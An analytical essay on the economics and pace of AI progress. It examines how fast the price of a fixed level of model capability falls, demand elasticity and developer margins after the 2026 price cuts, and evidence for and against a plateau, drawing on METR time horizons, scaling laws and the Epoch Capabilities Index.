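*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured the second and third of these quantities. It took token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from old copies of the website of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. It then multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used, as published by the research organisation Epoch AI, to get the cost of running each of three tests: GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), the mock AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software).

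They then fitted this regression to each test separately:

$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2\,t + \varepsilon$$

The logit of a score $Y$ is $\ln\frac{Y}{1-Y}$, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Because the regression controls for the score, $\beta_2$ measures how quickly the price changes over time among models with the same score. The main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price, since a cost-conscious buyer would ignore it.

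| Test | Yearly fall in price, main analysis | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a five- to tenfold fall each year. The software estimate is much weaker than the other two because it rests on 13 observations and its interval includes the possibility of no fall.

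Prices for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, help show how much of the fall came from better algorithms, because competition should keep those prices close to the cost of computing. For these models, the price of achieving a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year on the science test and 4.7-fold on the mathematics test. Hardware of a given performance gets about 30% cheaper each year, and removing that effect leaves a fall of about 3.2-fold a year on both tests.

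This threefold estimate depends on the choice of models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the price of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and adjusting for hardware removed that decline entirely. The main analysis keeps only models that improved on earlier ones in score or price, so it is likely to show progress. Its estimate is a fair guide to the prices available to a careful buyer, but not to what the average customer pays.

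Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the test. This can happen even as inference gets cheaper. If the price of inference falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the last.

Customers' higher spending accounts for about half of the improvement on the science test, measured in log-odds. In the main sample, the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 3.7 a year. Among models that cost the same to run, they only doubled. If a model answered half the questions correctly, its successor a year later would score 79% at the first rate and 66% at the second.

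The share was only 15 to 20% on the other two tests. Even on the science test, allowing for price made no difference to the trend when only record-setting models were counted. There were just seven of those, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either version of the result.

### Why estimates range from 5-fold to 900-fold

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price of a fixed level of capability was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are lower. Epoch AI used the price per token and so ignored the growing length of answers. It also included 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and it based each trend on far fewer models.

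Epoch AI's steepest price trend, for a score of 53% on the science test, rests on four models. In May 2024 the cheapest model that could reach this score cost $7.50 per million tokens, and by December another cost $0.12, a 63-fold fall in seven months. Fitting a trend and extending it to a full year gives the figure of roughly 900-fold.

Epoch AI's newer estimate, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), counts the whole cost of an answer. It tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, with annual falls of 16- to 19-fold on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games.

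The price also fell faster soon after a model first reached the score. At first it fell by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it was falling by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can charge a premium for a new capability until its rivals catch up.

Part of the fall therefore reflects pricing decisions, as one striking example may show. In January 2025, a score of 75% on the science test cost 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna achieved the same score for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less. That figure probably includes the 80% cut OpenAI made to Luna's price on 30 July 2026. If so, the cut accounts for a factor of five in the fall.

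*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, from the software company CatalystNeuro, gives a still larger drop of about thirtyfold over the year to August 2026. By all of these estimates, a fixed level of performance gets several times cheaper every year.

### Whether longer reasoning is a lasting burden

A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but the cost of inference recurs with every use. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent progress has relied too much on higher inference spending.

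Ord's main evidence concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the older model it was probably built from. The newer model did better even when both wrote answers of the same length, but the rest of its gain appeared only when it reasoned for longer, using up to 30 times as many tokens.

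| Test | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Gain from longer reasoning (percentage points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

This is one model from one company, and the training made the longer reasoning useful. Still, that reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, went further and argued that reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for longer reasoning, citing two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Using 100 times more computing per answer raised a mathematics score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more computing.

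Jean-Stanislas Denain replied in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). He accepted that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer reasoning, but he thought the 10,000 figure was weak because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, there were few data points, and better training methods can more than double the slope.

Denain's more important objection is that the burden doesn't last. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, another needed only 5 million to get the same score. Although each token cost more, the total cost was roughly a third as much. Denain estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs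 $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

He cautions that there is probably a size below which a model can't be a capable agent, however well its developer trains it. He adds that small models that learn by imitating large ones tend to be brittle, and that tests may overstate their abilities.

Ord has also tried to measure what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a chart from METR, which evaluates AI models, showing how long a task each model could handle at each level of spending. At their most economical, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for a software engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage. Models that could handle longer tasks tended to cost more per hour.

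Ord calls this moderate evidence. He suspects that the chart overstates the prices of OpenAI's models, which METR estimated from the price of an older model. OpenAI's models are also the expensive ones, so correcting their prices could remove much of the trend.

A rising bill alone doesn't establish the point. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for comparing an agent's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. If one model does an hour's work for $2 and its successor does ten hours' work for $20, the bill has grown tenfold but the customer still pays $2 per hour of work. Ord's hourly figures already allow for this, though they cover few models.

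Ord and Denain are largely describing different customers. The law firm's cost per contract rises from 2 cents to 20 if it always buys the best model, as Ord would expect, but falls to 0.2 cents if last year's quality is good enough, as Denain would expect. The lower cost is better for the firm but could be much worse for the developer's investors, because revenue from each contract falls by 90%.

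### When a lower price brings in more money

Revenue is price times use. If the price of tokens falls fivefold and customers use three times as many, revenue drops by 40%. If they use ten times as many, it doubles. Economists summarise the response with a number called the elasticity of demand, written $\epsilon$ here. If use $Q$ is proportional to $P^{-\epsilon}$, revenue is

$$R = PQ \propto P^{\,1-\epsilon}$$

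A price cut raises revenue only if the elasticity $\epsilon$ is greater than one. In the example, the elasticity is about 0.7 if use triples and about 1.4 if use grows tenfold.

Defenders of the spending often cite the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because they would make steam power worthwhile for many more purposes. But his argument was about how much coal would be used, and token use can rise sharply while revenue falls. Phillips (2026) points out in *The AI boom has a new complication* that customers' spending determines developers' revenue.

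The effect on data centres also depends on why the price fell. Suppose a developer earns $100 and spends $40 of it on computing, and then its token price drops to a fifth. Either each token now needs only a fifth of the computing, or the developer has simply accepted less money for it:

| Reason for the lower price | Growth in use | Developer's revenue | Payment for computing | Left for the developer |
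|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less computing per token | 3-fold | $60 | $24 | $36 |
| Less computing per token | 10-fold | $200 | $80 | $120 |
| Price war | 3-fold | $60 | $120 | −$60 |
| Price war | 10-fold | $200 | $400 | −$200 |

Data-centre owners sell computing. They do best in a price war among developers, at least until the developers' investors refuse to cover any more losses. They do worst when models become more efficient and demand doesn't grow enough to compensate, even though the technology hasn't failed.

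Token prices can fall while chip rents rise without reducing developers' margins, because the cost of a token is the chip's hourly rent divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. If the rent rises from $2 to $3 while better software raises output from 1 million to 4 million tokens an hour, the cost per million falls from $2 to $0.75. The developer could then halve its price from $4 to $2 and still increase its margin from 50% to about 63%. Phillips concludes from falling prices and rising rents that the cost of producing AI exceeds what developers can charge by a growing amount, but that doesn't follow.

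### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices repeatedly between July and September 2026. Woolf (2026) lists the changes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. Both companies charge separately for input (new text the model reads), output (text it writes) and cached input (text it has already processed and only has to reread). The price of cached input matters a great deal for coding agents, because they reread the whole conversation at every step. Woolf puts cached tokens at 96 to 99% of the tokens these agents use.

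The last column of this table shows what a hypothetical coding session would cost at these prices, with 2 million tokens of new input, 1 million of output and 97 million of cached input.

| Model line | Summer price per million tokens (input / output / cached) | Price at the end of September | Cost of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna | $1 / $6 / $0.10 | $0.10 / $0.50 / $0.01 | $17.70 → $1.67 |
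| OpenAI Sol | $5 / $30 / $0.50 | $2 / $10 / $0.10 | $88.50 → $23.70 |
| Anthropic Opus | $5 / $25 / $0.50 | $4 / $20 / $0.20 | $83.50 → $47.40 |
| Anthropic Fable | $10 / $50 / $1 | $10 / $50 / $0.25 | $167.00 → $94.25 |

Fable's headline prices did not change, yet the session became 44% cheaper. Woolf estimates a saving of 70 to 75%, which would be right if cached tokens made up nearly the whole bill. In this example they make up 97% of the tokens but only 58% of the original bill, because each one is so cheap.

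The price cuts appear to have mixed causes. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 takes less computing to run than Opus 5 and that its price reflects this. OpenAI's 80% cut to Luna's price looks more like a response to competition. A chart OpenAI published with the announcement compares models by quality and cost per task, and Woolf observes that without the cut Luna would have lost to a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The timing also suggests rivalry, since OpenAI and Anthropic both announced cheaper models on 22 September.

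### What happened after the DeepSeek shock

An earlier scare over DeepSeek is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on this question. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. At published prices, a million output tokens cost $2.19 from R1 and $60 from o1. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, as investors worried that AI would need far fewer chips than they had thought.

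Spending on data centres then rose. By Wachter and Wachter's count, the five hyperscalers' capex grew by more than two-thirds in 2025 and is on course to roughly double in 2026. Meta had announced a 2025 budget of $60 billion to $65 billion three days before Nvidia's fall, and it went on to spend $72 billion. Developers' revenue grew too, and Anthropic's was about twelve times higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

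Anyone who predicted in January 2025 that cheap models would soon reduce the demand for chips was wrong. But the episode is much weaker evidence about the price elasticity of demand. It wasn't a proper natural experiment, because DeepSeek's prices were available to everyone at once, which left no unaffected comparison group. Models also improved a lot over the following year, and agents created new uses for them, so demand would probably have grown even at the old prices. Nor does rising capex show that the spending was worthwhile, since companies that were overbuilding would also have spent more.

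### Use and spending in autumn 2026

Several indexes track the average price that customers pay per token. Phillips reported that Silicon Data's index fell 54%, from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to below $1 in October. An index from Ramp, which manages companies' spending, fell 48% between late February and October. Woolf cites data from Vercel, whose software connects developers to many models, showing that the average price fell to 43% of its April level.

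These figures fall when developers cut prices, but also when customers switch to smaller models or agents reread more text, so none of them is a price at fixed capability. At Fable's summer prices, the invented coding session without its cached tokens would cost $70 for 3 million tokens, or about $23 per million. With the cached tokens, it costs $167 for 100 million, or $1.67 per million. Including the cached tokens lowers the average price by 93% but more than doubles the bill.

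For spending to stay level, token use had to roughly double as these averages halved. Total spending by Vercel's customers rose, so they must have used at least 2.3 times as many tokens as in April. Ramp's data are less encouraging because businesses' spending on tokens was flat in August and September, even though their token use kept growing. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, said this had not happened before.

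This can fit with the third quarter's 48% rise in OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, because quarterly totals can hide a recent stall. For example, if monthly revenue had been $4 billion, $6 billion and $8 billion in the second quarter and then $9 billion in every month of the third, quarterly revenue would have grown by 50% despite no growth since July. But Anthropic's run rate rose by about $10 billion in October, so any stall there seems to have been brief. Ramp's customers may also be unrepresentative of the market.

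Kharazian told Phillips in November that the Ramp customers using AI most were slowing their spending the fastest, having found that cheap models can do much of the work. This is more worrying for developers than the two flat months. If heavy users are ahead of everyone else, other businesses may find the same before their spending reaches the level developers need. But heavy users had the most waste to cut, and a company can only switch a given job to a cheaper model once.

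Cheap rivals can reduce other AI developers' revenue without earning much themselves. If a customer moves $100 of work to a model that costs a tenth as much, the rival gains $10 and the other $90 leaves the industry, unless the customer spends it on more AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, but that share could understate their effect on the two companies' revenue.

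### What developers keep after paying for computing

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough test of whether price cuts are destroying its margins. Its computing and infrastructure expense covers both training and inference, so subtracting all of it from revenue gives the minimum margin on inference, before other costs of serving customers. As a share of revenue, that minimum was 28% in the first quarter of 2026, 52% in the second and 42% in the third.

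At Anthropic, at least, this does not look like a price war conducted at a loss. The third-quarter decline is still large, but the price cuts directly explain little of it. If they had not reduced revenue by $600 million, the minimum would have been about 44%. Most of the decline came from computing expense, which grew by 77% in the quarter while revenue grew by 47%. Anthropic rented much of that computing at short notice and at high prices, and it may also have trained more. The biggest price cuts came in September, so the fourth quarter will be a better test of their effect.

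Over a longer period, Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its spending on computing. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing about fourfold a year, a third as fast as revenue grew in the year to September.

### What each side should expect

Both sides expect prices to keep falling and token use to keep growing, so neither can claim those as a victory. They differ on the following:

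| Quantity | If falling costs support the investment | If falling costs undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for lower prices | Answers take less computing | Developers undercut one another |
| Token use | Grows faster than prices fall | Grows more slowly than prices fall |
| Spending by the heaviest users | Resumes growth as they find new tasks | Stays flat or falls as they move to cheaper models |
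| Developers' margins on inference | Hold steady or rise | Shrink towards zero |

Most of these will be measurable in 2027. For example, if Ramp's average token price halves again, its customers' token use has to double to keep their spending level. If prices halved over a whole year and spending fell, that would be good evidence of an elasticity below one, because improving models should have pushed spending up. Rising spending would be weaker evidence of an elasticity above one, because better models could have caused the increase regardless of price. To separate the effect of price from that of better models, a developer could cut the price of an existing model for a random selection of its customers and compare their spending with everyone else's. OpenAI and Anthropic both have the data and a strong commercial reason to do this.

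## Whether each generation of models improves less than the last

Whether customers find enough new uses for cheaper tokens depends partly on how quickly models improve. The plateau claim is that this improvement is slowing and that revenue will therefore fall short of expectations.

### What people predicted

The claim gained ground in November 2024, when The Information reported that some OpenAI employees thought the company's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had warned since 2022 that this approach was nearing its limits, took the news as confirmation.

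A month later OpenAI announced o3, which relied on reinforcement learning and long reasoning more than on a larger pretraining run. Earlier models had solved about 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, and OpenAI said o3 solved 25%. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* quotes the director of Epoch AI, Jaime Sevilla: "AI has hit a wall, and smashed it through." (The version OpenAI released in April 2025 solved only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it, which was still a large improvement.)

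The claim that each generation of models improves less than the last returned in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many users found it little better than the models they already had. Within days, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* whether AI might not get much better, and described a future of steady but gradual advances. Ed Zitron, a critic of the industry whom Newport interviewed, expected the AI market to be about $50 billion, not a trillion.

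Few of these predictions included a threshold or a date. Zitron's did include a number, and by the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of $108 billion. The claims about the models are harder to check because people meant different things by a plateau. Sutskever was talking about pretraining, and he expected researchers to find other ways to improve models. Newport was asking about AI as a whole.

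### Why each improvement takes more computing

The technical argument for a plateau comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as its developer uses more computing. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and several colleagues published a well-known version in 2020. They measured error by the loss. If a model gives probability $p$ to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$, so a confident wrong guess costs a lot. The average loss $L$ over a long text follows a power law in the computing $C$ used for training:

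$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $C_0$ is a constant, and Kaplan and his colleagues found that $\alpha$ was about 0.05. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 3.0:

| Loss | Computing, relative to the first model | Multiple of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1 | |
| 2.7 | 8 | 8.2 |
| 2.4 | 87 | 10.5 |
| 2.1 | 1,253 | 14.4 |

The loss falls by 0.3 each time, but the third fall takes more than a thousand times the original computing. Later versions of the law also include a minimum loss above zero, because nobody could predict every word of a text.

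Models can still improve as much each year as the year before, because developers keep adding computing. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the world's stock of Nvidia computing power doubles every 10 months, or grows 2.3-fold a year, and better methods make a model of given quality about three times cheaper to develop each year. If a developer's training computing and methods improved at those rates, the combined effect would match a roughly sevenfold increase in computing each year, and the loss would fall by 9% a year. That decline would slow only if one of the two rates slowed.

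A financial bust could cause model improvement to plateau. If the stock of chips stopped growing and only the methods improved, the loss would fall by about 5% a year. The fall may be smaller still, because developers find better methods partly by running experiments, which Epoch AI says took up most of OpenAI's computing in 2024.

The scaling law also doesn't predict how much more useful a model becomes as its loss falls. A model that predicts text slightly better might write slightly better emails, or it might solve a kind of problem that no earlier model could. Researchers have to test the models on tasks to find out.

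### Why "per generation" is a poor unit

People who felt let down by GPT-5 were comparing it with whatever they had used before, which for many was a model only a few months old. The size of the improvement depends heavily on that interval. If some measure of ability doubles every $d$ months, two models released $m$ months apart differ by a factor of

$$2^{m/d}$$

With a doubling time of 7 months, models 29 months apart differ about 18-fold and models 2 months apart differ by 22%, even though progress is equally fast in both cases.

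The first interval is the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. METR's time horizon, the length of task in skilled-human time that a model completes half the time, allows a comparison. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 and the two models just before it, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has the one for GPT-4:

| GPT-5 (2 hours 17 minutes) compared with | Months between releases | Expected ratio if horizons double every 7 months | Measured ratio |
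|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (5 minutes) | 29 | 18 | 25 |
| o3 (1 hour 32 minutes) | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4 (1 hour 50 minutes) | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

GPT-5 was therefore at or above the earlier trend in every comparison. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 and GPT-5 were each a major improvement on the previous GPT generation, and attributed the disappointment with GPT-5 to more frequent releases.

GPT-5 disappointed even some people who followed the measurements. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring the time horizon to 8 hours by then. Developers had done that training, and several had also completed runs much larger than GPT-4's, but no very large jump followed. Progress had still sped up, with horizons doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024.

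### How METR measures progress

METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then has each model attempt the tasks and fits a curve that links the model's chance of success to the human time $t$:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $b$ measures how quickly its chance of success drops as tasks get longer. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months for six years. The best model then had a horizon of about an hour.

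METR has estimated the speed several times since:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, original tasks, models since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| January 2026, revised tasks, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026, revised tasks, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

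The last row comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that the best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

Every estimate since March 2025 gives a shorter doubling time than the original, which counts against the claim of a plateau. The exact speed is much less certain. In January 2026, METR dropped 15 flawed tasks and added 73. That change alone cut the doubling time from 165 days to 131, and it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered GPT-4's by 35% or more. Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 would imply a doubling every 4.2 months, slower than the 3.6 months METR reports, but the two horizons come from different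 tasks.

Long tasks are a particular problem because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that take a person 8 hours or more. It estimated the times for the rest.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how errors in the measured times people take to complete tasks would affect METR's results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make the time horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change how fast their horizons grow. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR's stronger testers had done the harder tasks, which would also distort the doubling time.

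*WeirdML Time Horizons*, an independent test, found a similar rate, with time horizons doubling every 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026. It put GPT-5's horizon at 14.5 hours, about four times METR's revised estimate, so a model's horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it.

Doubling a model's time horizon may also be harder at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were barely easier for AI than tasks taking 30. A model's horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023, so some of the fast growth over the next two years was less impressive than it looked.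 The best models' horizons have since passed that range and have kept doubling at least as fast.

### When a test runs out of hard questions

Progress on a test can appear to level off once models answer nearly every question correctly. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. GPT-3 scored about 44%, GPT-4 about 86% and GPT-4.1 about 90%. The last gain looks small, but only about 14 points remained after GPT-4, and some of the exam's official answers are wrong.

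METR's test has had a similar problem. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra decided in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast had been much too low. But the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks, so the interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR measured 27 hours on harder tasks, which is close to the original forecast.

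The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, tries to avoid saturation by combining many tests of different difficulty. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and tests on a single scale. In a simple version, a model of capability $C$ taking a test of difficulty $D$ scores

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

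where $a$ measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If $a$ is 1 and capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. Raising its capability by 2 brings the score to 88%, another 2 brings it to 98%, and another 2 to 99.8%. The model improves by the same amount each time, while its score rises by 38 points, then 10, then less than 2. A harder test would still show the full improvement, and the index gives such tests more influence on the result.

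Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for a change in how fast the best score on its index was rising. It found that the score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up less, by 40%, from October 2024. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, and the second is just before the reports of a plateau.

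The index's points measure how likely a model is to pass tests, and a point gained today may not be worth as much to a customer as one gained in 2023. The tests also favour certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures, but all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

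### Whether progress at Anthropic doubled its speed

Anthropic's internal data provide recent evidence against a plateau. METR examined the data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, and it found no strong diminishing returns so far.

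Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence to avoid helping other developers, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding also applies mainly to well-specified tasks, where AI was already strongest.

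The part METR could publish allows a less dramatic reading. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models, which uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The recent trend on that chart is about 29 points a year, but the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before. *Over eight months of progress in two* had reported the same jump earlier.

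Forecasts depend on whether a large gain came from a one-time increase in model size or a lasting increase in the speed of research. Suppose a developer's models usually gain 15 points a year, and one year a larger model adds another 14. The gain that year is 29 points, but the next year's is 15 again. If the extra gain came instead from AI assistance doubling the speed of research, the next year's gain should be 29 points or more.

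AI research may itself get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether growing help from AI can outweigh this if the number of chips and researchers stays fixed. One requirement is that each doubling of all the research done so far at least doubles the research that the same chips can do. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of past research produces 1.07 doublings, just enough for progress to keep accelerating, but with an uncertainty range of 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that also allow for other uncertainties, progress accelerates without limit in 49% of cases. In the rest, it eventually slows unless developers keep adding chips.

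Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks Anthropic's experience is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments is already severely slowing research, though it could do so later. Davidson also suggests that part of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a while.

### How a small gain in accuracy makes a much longer task possible

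Scores on short questions can level off while models become far more useful for long jobs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) explain why in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Suppose a task has many steps, an error at any step ruins it, and the model gets each step right with probability $p$. It completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$, so the number of steps it can complete half the time is

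$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 138. On a test of single steps, the gain would be only half a percentage point, which looks like a plateau, but the model can now do tasks twice as long because it makes half as many errors per step.

On real tasks, a model can sometimes correct its mistakes and get further than the formula implies. But Sinha and colleagues found that models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier mistakes, so accuracy can decline as a task goes on. Reasoning before each step largely prevented this.

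By the same arithmetic, a business that wants a 100-step job to succeed 99% of the time needs a model that gets 99.99% of steps right. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate, but only 25 minutes for 80%. If METR's curve also held at 99%, the horizon would be about 30 seconds. That is a long extrapolation, and many customers can tolerate failures if checking an answer is quick. But the shorter horizons at higher success rates help explain how a model can do very well in tests and still disappoint a company that wants to leave it unsupervised.

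### What supports the case for a slowdown

The developers' own figures suggest that the doubts raised about pretraining in late 2024 were justified. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models, measured on private code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

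Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. The loss began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3. Ord suspects that this uneven improvement is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it has little of the private code, and during this period it also changed how it divides text into tokens, which can alter the loss by itself.

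On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own losses and explained why they are an incomplete measure. Pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns later from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
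| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, known inside OpenAI as Orion, has the lowest pretraining loss of the four, but o3, whose loss is close to GPT-4o's, scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Sutskever was largely right about pretraining at the time, but it was wrong to infer that models would stop improving.

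Gains from reinforcement learning could also slow. According to Epoch AI, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding it at the current rate for only one or two more years before they reached the limits of their computing capacity. That period could last until early 2027, so the expected slowdown may not have happened yet. Pretraining gains also returned in 2026, which gives developers a second way to keep improving their models.

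Part of the measured progress came from spending more on each answer, which accounted for about half of the progress on one science test. Gundlach and colleagues mention an extreme case in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of o3 on a set of visual puzzles. If spending per answer can't keep growing, that part of the progress should slow.

Models are also weak at work that a computer can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November report. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, so the results are better evidence that AI is behind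 in this kind of work than that it has stopped progressing.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measured how well agents do the work that its own researchers give them, supports the same conclusion. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a time horizon about a tenth of the 27 hours in METR's tests. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems.

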